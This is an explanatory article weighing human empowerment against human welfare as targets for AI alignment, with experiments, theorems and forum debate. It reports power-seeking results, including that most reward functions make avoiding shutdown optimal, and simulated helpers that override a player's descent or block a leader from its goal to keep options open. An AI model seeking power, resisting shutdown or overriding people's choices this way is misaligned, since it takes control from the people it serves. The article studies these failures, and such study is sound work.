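# Human empowerment versus human welfare as an alignment target

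## What the two targets are

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with what people value. It requires an alignment target, which is what an AI system should aim for on people's behalf. Most work in the field uses some form of welfare as the target, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. In practice, the system tries to learn what people prefer and then bring it about. A smaller group of researchers proposes human empowerment as the target. They think an AI should increase people's power to bring about whatever they may want, and that it can do this without knowing what that is.

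Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give an example in *AvE* that separates the two targets. Heavy objects block a hallway that a person is trying to get through. A robot could carry the person to where it thinks they are going, or it could move the objects aside and let them walk. If the robot has guessed the destination correctly, the person arrives either way, and being carried may well be quicker. If the guess is wrong, or the person changes their mind halfway, carrying them takes them to the wrong place, while clearing the hallway lets them go anywhere it leads. Du and colleagues do not think that clearing the path is always better, because the appropriate kind of help depends, in their view, on the context.

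### Three accounts of welfare

Following Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three types. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reproduces Parfit's definitions, then proposes a broader classification.

Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, only the duration and intensity of an experience matter. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as the experience of writing a great novel. While using it, you wouldn't know that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, and they take this to show that something besides experience matters to how well a life goes.

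Desire theories easily explain the refusal, because people want to write the novel and on the machine they never do. These theories hold that a person is better off the more their preferences are fulfilled, and the corresponding target is called preference satisfaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*, the view owes its present dominance to welfare economics, because pleasure is hard to measure and compare between people, whereas economists could infer preferences from observable choices. The view struggles with cases like Parfit's addictive drug, which gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning that the addict can always satisfy at no cost. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction counts as a benefit. Defenders can give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or count only the desires a fully informed person would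 have, though a fully informed mathematician might still want above all to count blades of grass.

Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics find this elitist. But a list can include autonomy, so such a theory can treat running one's own life as part of a good life.

None of these theories is an instruction to promote welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a person could hold a very élitist view of welfare and still believe that no one should ever interfere in other people's lives for their own good. Making welfare an alignment target adds the instruction, telling a machine to promote it.

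### Welfare as something to maximize

That step needs a number. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial which actions lead to good results, the number comes from a reward function, which scores what happens. Nobody can write down a reward function for a good human life, so researchers try to infer one from people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this approach and describes it as dominant in the theory and practice of alignment.

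One source of evidence is behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer, from a record of what someone did, a reward function that would make those actions optimal or close to it. Since people make mistakes, their choices are usually modelled as noisy, with the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of c). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always picking the best option.

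Ratings are the other main source. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarizes a method in which people compare pairs of short segments of a system's behaviour and mark the one they prefer. A learning algorithm fits a reward function to those comparisons, and the system trains on that function while people keep comparing new segments.

Either procedure produces an estimate of preferences, which may differ considerably from welfare on any of the three accounts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list systematic errors that the noise assumption leaves out, including loss aversion and the misjudging of small and large probabilities. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's more troublesome finding that, even with a bias towards simpler models, the same record of behaviour fits both a person trying to satisfy their preferences and one trying to frustrate them.

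### The assistance game

The assistance game is the clearest statement of the preference target. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), under that name. They begin with two flaws in the plan of learning a person's reward function and acting on it. First, a robot that sees people wanting coffee in the morning would come to want coffee itself, when it should want the human to have some. Second, efficient behaviour can teach a robot too little, because someone who quickly brews a cup while it watches has not shown it where the spare beans are.

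The game has two players, a human and a robot. It starts with a randomly chosen state of the world and a randomly chosen parameter θ, which determines what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how probable each value was. At every step, both players see the current state, act, and see each other's action. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot always aims to maximize the expected sum of the human's reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted, but its belief about θ changes as the human acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

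Their office-supplies example shows how much the human's choice of evidence matters. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human acting as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, averages the remaining range to get 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that the human was nearly indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 on their own move and gains 3.2 on the robot's. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither behavior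 has to be programmed in.

This approach depends on the true value of θ being among those the robot considers. If it isn't, or if the robot's model of how people act is wrong, the robot can become confident in the wrong goal and help with that instead. Because of this weakness, Du and colleagues looked for a way to help people without inferring their goals.

### Empowerment

The empowerment target comes from a measure that predates the alignment debate. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a single utility function that could guide any organism or robot, so that designers would not have to invent a new one for each task. They noticed that animals strive for control, people for money and power, and Othello players for positions that leave them many moves. In each case, the goal is a situation in which many different actions are possible.

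To measure this, they borrowed from communication theory and treated the world as a noisy channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends a message by carrying out a sequence of actions, and what it senses some steps later is the message that arrives. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. It is I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions A are known. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

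Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which leads to a different room. If it presses them equally often, knowing which button it pressed removes one bit of uncertainty about the room. If each button leads to a random room, knowing which one it pressed removes no uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero however many buttons there are. The mutual information is also zero if each button reliably leads to its own room but the agent always presses the left one, because there is no uncertainty to remove.

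That last zero seems wrong as a measure of power, since the agent could have pressed the other button. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used the channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

E = max I(A; S), with the maximum taken over all probability distributions for the action sequence A.

This is empowerment. It measures what an agent could do and ignores what the agent in fact does. (A later variant, effective empowerment, uses the person's actual behaviour and drops the maximum.)

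When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless grid where it can step in four directions or stay put. After one step it can be in any of 5 places, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. After five steps it can be in any of 61, which gives about 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby slightly lowers empowerment because the agent can't reach some cells. If the agent can sense the box and push it, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. Death reduces empowerment to zero because every action then has the same effect.

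Calculating empowerment requires a list of possible actions and the probability of each later state given those actions. It does not require a goal, because it does not rank one state above another. This makes the measure attractive for an assistant that does not know what its user wants, but it also means that a room full of books scores the same as an equally accessible room full of broken glass.

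Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C. A robot that infers goals mistakes this for B, opens B, and leaves the person unable to get where they were going. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment makes no guess and compares what each set of open doors would allow. Staying put counts as an outcome, as it does on the grid:

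| Open doors | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (stay) | 0 bits |
| B | 2 (stay, B) | 1 bit |
| B and C | 3 (stay, B, C) | about 1.58 bits |
| A, B, C and D | 3 (stay, B, C) | about 1.58 bits |

Opening A adds nothing because the person does not fit through it, and D adds nothing because it leads to the same place as C. So the robot opens B and C, and the person walks through C. The example favors empowerment in one respect, because the robot can open both doors. If it could open only one, B and C would score 1 bit each, and the robot would have no reason under this measure to pick the one the person wanted.

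### From one's own empowerment to someone else's

In the 2005 work, an agent maximizes its own empowerment, whereas an assistant has to choose actions that raise someone else's. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, worked out what this could mean for robots in general. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws say that a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey human orders, and must protect its own existence, with earlier laws taking priority. Salge and Polani object that the laws are written in ordinary language. Lawyers argue about what "harm" means, and a robot has even less basis for deciding.

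"Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics" replaces each of Asimov's laws with a channel capacity. For protection, the robot maximizes the capacity from the human's actions to what the human later senses. For obedience, it uses the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, which is high when the robot stays within the human's influence and responds predictably. For self-preservation, it uses its own empowerment, which falls to zero if the robot breaks down.

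In one of their simulations, a laser beam keeps a person from passing. The robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximizes that empowerment will move there even without being given the goal of letting the person past. It has this incentive only when the person is close enough to get past the beam within the planning horizon, the number of steps ahead that the calculation covers. The robot also has a reason to stay out of the person's immediate surroundings, where it would be in the way.

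Salge and Polani offer the proposal as a set of heuristics, secondary to whatever job the robot has, and do not claim that it is a complete ethics for robots. The robot must be able to recognize a human and model what that human can do and perceive. The planning horizon is a harder problem. A robot that looks a few steps ahead might stop a bullet, but it would count an environmental law only as a loss, because the law restricts people now for the sake of options they will have much later. They conjecture that with a long enough horizon, obedience and self-preservation would both follow from the human's empowerment alone, because a broken or unresponsive robot is of little use to the human.

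### A philosophical relative

The idea of judging how people are doing by what they are able to do predates this debate. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described a disabled person who cannot move about as others can but is no less happy, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition or has learned to expect little. His disadvantage doesn't show up in a measure of utility, or in a measure of goods if he has the same goods as everyone else. Sen argued that both measures miss "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, get enough food and take part in the life of the community.

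In the capability approach that grew out of this lecture, capabilities are the things a person has a real opportunity to do or be, and functionings are those the person has achieved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of someone who has a legal right to vote but lacks the capability because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and they have no transport. Empowerment is similar because it depends on what would actually happen if the person acted, so clearing the hallway does not empower someone who cannot move along it.

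In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) also identified where this way of thinking differs from preference satisfaction. In standard economic theory, a person would be exactly as well off if every option disappeared except the one they were going to choose. On that theory, a person who wants to go through door C loses nothing when door B closes, but their empowerment drops from 1.58 bits to 1 bit.

Unlike empowerment, Sen's capabilities are not measured in bits. The capability approach is itself a view about welfare, so a supporter of the welfare target could adopt it, and it does not treat all options as equal. Choosing between two equally good brands of washing liquid is a capability, but a trivial one for most purposes. A count of reachable states gives that choice one bit, the same as the choice of whether to vote. Sen thought that weighing capabilities against one another was "inescapably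 evaluational". Empowerment still requires a judgment even though it counts every distinguishable state equally, because somebody has to decide which differences between states the calculation will register. Salge and Polani acknowledge that how a designer models the human's senses greatly affects which human abilities the robot will protect.

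## The case for empowerment

Supporters of empowerment think it is a safer target than a guess about what someone wants. They have tested this in simulations and with real users, and a 2024 theorem connects a person's empowerment to how well that person achieves their goals.

### Testing empowerment against goal inference

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in a simulation where a person on a small grid was trapped behind blocks that only a robot could move. The robot saw where the person and the blocks were, but not which square the person was trying to reach. One version of the robot inferred the person's goal by giving each candidate square a probability and updating the probabilities whenever the person acted. Another version estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 random futures and counting the different arrangements of person and blocks that resulted.

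They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps. With the person at the center of the grid and a block on each side, the results were:

| Robot | Success | Mean steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
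| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the robot was mistaken or unsure about the person's goal and pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new information about the goal, so the two stayed there until time ran out. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment moves the block away, because that gives the person more places to go.

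The size of the advantage depends on the set-up. When the person started in a corner behind two blocks, goal inference never fell below 90%. The form of goal inference tested was also simple, and a robot that treated the person's waiting as evidence might have escaped the deadlock. Du and colleagues concluded that goal inference works better when the set of possible goals is small and correct, and they suggested combining it with empowerment.

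Twenty people then tested the idea by playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots that could change the player's inputs. Neither copilot could see the landing site. Both learned from a reward for landing there, and one also got a bonus for empowerment. Channel capacity takes too long to calculate during live play, so the bonus was based on a rough substitute, how widely the lander's final position varied across ten random simulations. People landed successfully in 33% of their attempts with the bonus copilot and 17% with the other. The bonus copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft without being told to, although it just hovered when the bonus was too large.

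Both copilots also trained on landing, so this result supports adding empowerment to a task reward. The experiment didn't compare empowerment with explicit goal inference. Players rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they asked.

### Cannell's argument

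Jacob Cannell (2022), in the forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argued for human empowerment as the target for AI systems far more capable than a copilot. He starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources, knowledge and survival. A person who wants to paint and a person who wants to found a company can both use more money and more years of healthy life. An AI that provides these helps either of them, so in Cannell's view it "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values".

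He adds that values change. Cannell is thinking about futures in which people live for thousands of years, perhaps as digital minds, and he expects the values that differ most from empowerment to be the ones most likely to drift. An AI that locked in today's version of them could do enormous damage, whereas one that empowered people would leave them able to pursue whatever they came to care about. (For the short term, he would supplement empowerment with learned human values.)

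Cannell also thinks empowerment is unusually resistant to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it. His reason is that over a long enough planning horizon, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals begin by gaining power.

He sets out the argument as four claims and says that at least one must be true:

- Agents in realistic environments do not converge on seeking empowerment.
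- An approximate drive for empowerment is not useful to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's.
- AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
- The difference between a selfish AGI and an altruistic one comes down to whose empowerment it maximizes.

Cannell rejects the first three. He finds convergence intuitively obvious and well supported, thinks the usefulness of an empowerment drive mostly follows from it, and expects any powerful AI to need a model of the world that includes itself and other people. That leaves the fourth. If it is true, people working on selfish AGI are also solving most of the technical problems of altruistic AGI, and almost any technical reason a human-empowering AI could not work would also apply to a self-empowering one.

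But the four claims leave out the possibility that an AGI could model people very well and still be much harder to direct towards their empowerment than towards its own. One commenter doubted that an AI would pick up a robust concept of empowerment, and had no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. Cannell replied that he meant a quantity built into the AI's objective, not a concept it would learn from examples. The designer must still connect that quantity to the right beings in the AI's model of the world. Cannell calls this problem fundamental, though he says selfish AGI faces it too.

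### Does convergence make power good for people?

The fourth claim is about how hard it would be to build an AI that empowers humans. Whether people should want one depends on whether "most agents seek power" implies "more power is what is good for them".

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the first half of that step mathematically. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by the reward an agent could obtain from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions.

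A small example shows how Turner and colleagues' argument works. Suppose an agent can go left to room A or right to a hall with doors to rooms B and C, and it stays forever in whichever room it enters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms, and going right is best in four of them. Whenever left is best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right best, so left can't be best more than half the time. They proved general versions of this result for environments with the same kind of symmetry. Shutdown resembles room A because it is a single state with no way out, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being shut down.

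The theorems cover optimal behavior in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and "most" means that every reassignment of rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues point out that designers do not choose reward functions at random. People do not choose their goals at random either, so a result about most possible goals may not hold for a particular person's goals.

More importantly, the agent in the example gains from going right only because it then enters the better room. If it stood in the hall forever with both doors open, it would keep its options but gain nothing. Power is valuable here because the agent uses it, and an AI that maximizes someone's power has no built-in reason to prefer that the person use it.

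The best first move sometimes leads to the less powerful position. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final states, and another leads to a state from which it can reach two of those three more directly. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first state has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. Yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best final state is usually one of the two it reaches more directly.

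Turner and colleagues' measure also assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. Some lottery ticket will win, but it would be odd to say that every buyer has the power to win. They therefore offer a variant based on the best strategy the agent knows. An assistant needs a similar measure, since options that people can't find or understand are of little use to them.

Finally, power in this sense differs from empowerment measured in bits. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which an agent's empowerment alternates between horizons with odd and even numbers of steps, so it never settles on a long-run value. Their results about power therefore do not automatically apply to Cannell's proposal, which relies on long-run empowerment. Instrumental convergence gives a good reason to expect that power will often help people, but it does not show that the most empowering action is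 best for them.

### A theorem about reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, tried to close this gap by proving something about the person whom an AI assists. They used effective empowerment, the variant based on how the person in fact behaves. At each step, they take the information that the person's current action carries about a state some random number of steps later. They then add this up over time, with later steps counting for less. The theorem is

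√E ≤ (β/e) × J,

where E is effective empowerment and e is the constant 2.718. J is the reward the person obtains, averaged over the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The person is noisily rational, following the same exponential rule as in inverse reinforcement learning, and judges the value of each action correctly given how the assistant behaves.
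- Rewards are spread uniformly over states. Every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among the possible states is equally likely, so no state is more likely to matter than another.
- The person can reach every state. The proof also takes the distant future not to depend on where the person is now, which would be wrong in a world with irreversible mistakes.
- The horizon is long, so that later states count for almost as much as earlier ones.

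The proof shows that, over a long horizon, a person's actions carry no more information about where they end up than about which reward function they have. If every action were worth the same to a noisily rational person, they would choose at random, and their actions would carry no information about their reward function. So if E is large, some actions must be worth considerably more to the person than others, which sets a lower bound on J.

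Suppose β is about 5.4, so that β/e is 2. An assistant with an effective empowerment (E) of 1 has an average reward (J) of at least 0.5, and one with an E of 2.25 has a J of at least 0.75. But the first might deliver 0.9 and the second exactly 0.75. An AI that maximized E would then choose the second assistant, even though its average reward is lower. This is consistent with the theorem, which only guarantees a minimum J. And since J is an average over possible goals, a particular person can be worse off even when J rises.

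The assumption about rewards also matters a great deal. People may care whether a room is clean, but they don't care about the position of each speck of dust. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximizing channel capacity can go badly wrong for this reason. In the paper's example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to act. One interface lets them achieve any of the goals. The other blocks all four and gives them seven switches that do nothing they care about. The first interface has a channel capacity of 3.70 bits and the second has 9 bits, so the assistant chooses the second.

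Effective empowerment avoids this mistake, because someone pursuing a goal has no reason to play with the switches, so their actual behavior has no influence through them. But it is vulnerable to another problem that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe. If an interface that gives people what they ask for 90% of the time is rewired so that everyone who asks for tea gets coffee and vice versa, people never get what they want. Yet their choices influence the result just as much as before, and the information measures don't change.

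Myers and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that the person knows how the assistant will respond, and so would learn to ask for the other drink. The guarantee therefore depends on people understanding their assistant, which is a strong assumption when the assistant is a very capable AI. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that a guarantee must be based on how likely people are to achieve their goals. That requires a list of possible goals, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

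### Assistants in a shared kitchen

Myers and colleagues also wanted a method that would work in larger environments, so they trained neural networks to estimate which future states are likely to follow from the current one, both with and without knowledge of the person's latest action. The difference between the two estimates indicates how much that action matters, and the assistant receives it as a reward. On harder versions of Du and colleagues' grid, with five to ten blocks, the new method did much better than the original, which did worse than acting at random.

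The main test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human play took the human's part. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
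| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In the cramped room, effective empowerment scored more than twice as much as reward inference. But an assistant acting at random scored 69.26 there, so the gap reflects the poor performance of this version of reward inference as much as the benefits of empowerment. Effective empowerment still beat random action by a substantial margin, about 22 points, and it came first in all three kitchens. In the coordination ring, the assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a second pot was nearly full.

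The experiments involved no real people, and the assistant could observe every action of the simulated cook. The experiments also did not measure effects on bystanders, which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) later examined.

### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often begin well but continue past a point where the programmer has a decision to make, so the programmer accepts a long block and then has to repair part of it. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant to write the predictable code and leave the decisions to the programmer.

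Their training method cuts a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates how probable the next stretch of the program is, given only the code before the cut. The method selects the longest stretch whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold the researchers choose. It then trains the assistant to suggest that stretch, without anyone having to rate suggestions.

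With η at 0.32, the value in the simulated tests, the stretch must have a probability of at least about 80%. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability of 90%, the suggestion ends after two tokens. With η at 4, the value in the study with real programmers, the minimum falls to 1 in 16 and the same suggestion can run to 26 tokens. So the assistant may stop because it has reached a real decision, or only because many small uncertainties have added up.

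The connection to empowerment is fairly loose. Ellis and colleagues treat one-step effective empowerment as the information that a programmer's next token carries about the later text. This can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself, so writing predictable text gives the programmer little empowerment. They estimate that uncertainty from a single example, using a language model in place of the human. This gives a rough estimate of an upper limit on one-step empowerment, and the assistant learns to take over the text where the estimate is low. The method never calculates what the programmer will be able to do afterwards, so a variable name can get the same score as the choice of an algorithm when they are equally hard to predict.

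The method nevertheless worked well in simulation. Ellis and colleagues tested it on 554 competitive programming problems, with Google's Gemma 3 27B model playing the programmer. When helped by an assistant trained this way and based on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative assistant, whether untrained or trained by another method.

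Eighteen people then used the Llama empowerment assistant on one of two Python problems. They also used an untrained version that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Most (78%) said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted about a quarter fewer characters per accepted suggestion. But it also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 each compared with 21.

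These results suggest that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves more to them. The main result measures what participants preferred. Ellis and colleagues also report participants' editing behavior, but not their success rates, so the study doesn't show that people wrote better programs with the assistant. It also didn't compare the assistant with one trained on human preferences, so it can't settle which target is better.

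*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that the field still concentrates on agents that complete tasks by themselves, and that it risks producing increasingly capable agents that fewer people know how to use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimizing assistants for short-term user satisfaction may undermine users' empowerment in the long term.

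## The case for welfare, and the dispute over paternalism

The main argument for welfare as the target is that power is a means to other things. People want money, time and freedom of movement largely for what they can do with them, and doing those things often uses up the money, time or freedom. An AI that maximizes a person's options therefore has a reason to resist many of the choices that make the options worth having.

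### Choices that close off other choices

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues call this problem perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment, which is their own method. Their example is having a child. A family with a child has far fewer places to go on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that gets in the way of people having children.

Commenters on Cannell's forum post, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, added more cases. Stephen Zhao mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree in protest. Zhao thinks people want to be able to commit to a decision and its consequences, even when this reduces their empowerment. The protesters need to lose options, because they would be less of an obstacle if they could easily walk away. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI trying to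 empower him would have him accumulate resources and never spend them.

An example shows how much the two targets can differ. Suppose a person wants to reach one of four destinations, and an assistant can set up one of two plans. Under plan A, the person picks a destination and gets there half the time, but otherwise stays where they are. Under plan B, the assistant takes them to destination 1 for certain.

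A free choice among four destinations carries 2 bits, but under plan A the choice takes effect only half the time, so the person's empowerment is 1 bit. Under plan B their empowerment is 0 bits, because the same thing happens whatever they do. An assistant that maximizes empowerment always picks A.

Suppose the person is well off if and only if they reach the destination they want. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.5. Plan B succeeds with probability p, the probability that they want destination 1. An assistant that maximizes welfare therefore chooses plan B when p is above 0.5. If p is 0.9, the empowerment maximizer still chooses plan A, which gives the person a 50% chance of reaching the destination they want, although plan B would give them a 90% chance. It would choose plan A even if that plan worked only one time in ten, because plan A would still provide 0.2 bits of empowerment and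 plan B provides none.

Effective empowerment has nearly the same problem. If p is 0.9 and the other three destinations are equally likely, the person's choices are fairly predictable and plan A's score falls to about 0.31 bits, which is still higher than the other plan's score of zero. The two plans tie only when the person is certain to choose destination 1.

The welfare maximizer does better only if its estimate of p is good, and supporters of empowerment expect that estimate to be wrong often. But the objection about giving up options applies even when the assistant knows what the person wants. If the person has just said they want destination 1, and the assistant knows they mean it, maximizing channel capacity still leads it to choose plan A.

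A designer could combine the two scores by multiplying the empowerment in bits by some weight and adding the probability of success. With a weight of 0.1, plan A scores 0.6, so the assistant switches to B only when p is above 0.6. It then needs somewhat stronger evidence before it closes off the other destinations, which seems sensible. With a weight of 0.5 or more, plan A scores at least 1, so no amount of evidence makes B the better plan.

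### Helpers that get in the way

Du and colleagues gave their Lunar Lander copilot a combined score of this kind. To keep the player in control, the copilot changed the player's input only if that input scored worse than the best action by more than a set margin. When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Zhao explains that approaching the ground reduces the lander's empowerment. The margin presumably gave the player little protection because the copilot judged inputs by the same score, which treated descending as a mistake.

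Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) observed similar behaviour in a simulated helper in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They trained the helper to assist another program, the leader, by increasing the variety of states the leader could reach within a certain number of steps, a measure closely related to effective empowerment. The leader had already learned to go for an apple, but the helper's reward did not include the apple.

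In one test, the apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In another, the door was always open and the apple was in a dead end, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. Helpers that planned far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps passed both tests. A helper that gave weight to later steps but planned only a short way ahead stood at the entrance to the dead end and kept the leader out. A dead end offers few places to go, so by the helper's measure, blocking the leader prevented a bad decision.

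Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method on the same tests with three horizons:

| Planning horizon | Opened the door | Kept out of the leader's way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | No | Yes |
| 3 steps | Yes | No |
| 12 steps | No | No |

The method did not pass both tests at any horizon. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the approximation it uses caused the failures, because it mixes the helper's own empowerment with the leader's. If so, the table is weak evidence about empowerment calculated properly. For comparison, a helper that was rewarded whenever the leader got the apple succeeded every time.

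The same researchers found that protecting options can work very well when it serves the leader's goal. In a game of tag, three helpers that maximized the leader's choices shielded it from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because a measure of choice gives feedback at every step, whereas the reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches the leader. Keeping options open helps a leader escape, but a leader that wants an apple in a dead end has to give up some options to reach it.

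### Would looking further ahead help?

Cannell's main reply to Zhao is that the game is too short. He says in the comments on his post that hovering maximizes only short-sighted empowerment. In a more realistic version, the lander would eventually run out of fuel, a crash would kill the pilot, and a pilot who landed safely could carry on with the mission for years, so an AI that looked that far ahead would land.

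He also thinks that most "spending" of power really exchanges one kind of power for another. Money spent on an evening with friends becomes social influence, and the submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. His example of a real sacrifice is an expensive meal eaten at home alone. For short-term pleasures like this, Cannell would have the AI learn what people value, which he expects to be much easier than learning their long-term values. He says this exception is why his title includes "almost".

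Zhao doubted that any definition of empowerment would be safe to maximize. A short horizon produces the hovering copilot, while a long one produces an AI that always pushes you to save more money. A fixed cutoff causes odd behavior near it, and Zhao did not think a cutoff that adapts to the situation would be easy to build. Zhao also considered an AI that protects options until it detects that someone means to commit to something, and then switches to goal inference, but this seemed to bring back many of the familiar problems of alignment.

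The two partly address different cases. A longer planning horizon helps when the lost options come back, since the leader can walk back out of the dead end and a pilot on the ground is free to do other things. But when the loss is lasting, looking further ahead makes the choice look worse. An AI that plans one month ahead treats a month-long commitment and a lifelong one the same, while an AI that plans decades ahead will count the lifelong one as a far greater loss.

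Having a child is a commitment of the second kind. Cannell notes in his post that children usually share their parents' interests and can help them live longer, so a calculation over a long enough period might favor having them. But the AI's support would then depend on whether children increase their parents' power, which is not why most people want them. His other remedy, learned values for short-term goods, doesn't cover this case either, because raising a child is one of the longest-term projects people take on.

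### Fun and suffering

Cannell believes that much of what people care about comes from empowerment. He describes curiosity, social status and fun as subgoals or manifestations of it. If that is right, an AI that maximizes human empowerment would preserve most of what makes life good.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the claim could mean two things. People might have an inborn desire for empowerment and learn from experience that fun and status help them get it, or they might have an inborn desire for fun itself, which evolution favored because it tended to make our ancestors more capable. Byrnes thinks the first reading is wrong, because people and animals do things for fun long before they have any basis for knowing that it will empower them. On the second reading, people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI aiming at empowerment "would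 want different things for us, than we want for ourselves."

Cannell mostly accepted the second reading, since he thinks empowerment is too complex for a brain to calculate directly. This is a significant concession, because if fun only approximates empowerment, the two will sometimes conflict, and an AI that pursues empowerment will then choose it over fun. The problem is even clearer with suffering. Two lives can offer the same options even if one is painful throughout, and the measure does not distinguish between them unless the pain limits what the person can do.

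Another comment under the post points out that the values furthest from empowerment, which Cannell expects to drift the most, also determine what kind of future people would build. One civilization might fill the universe with diverse societies, another with matter arranged to maximize pleasure, and a third with paperclips, the field's standard example of a worthless goal. All three would first acquire power, so we cannot tell which one we are heading for by measuring power. People can accept that their descendants will have different values and still care a great deal about how those values develop.

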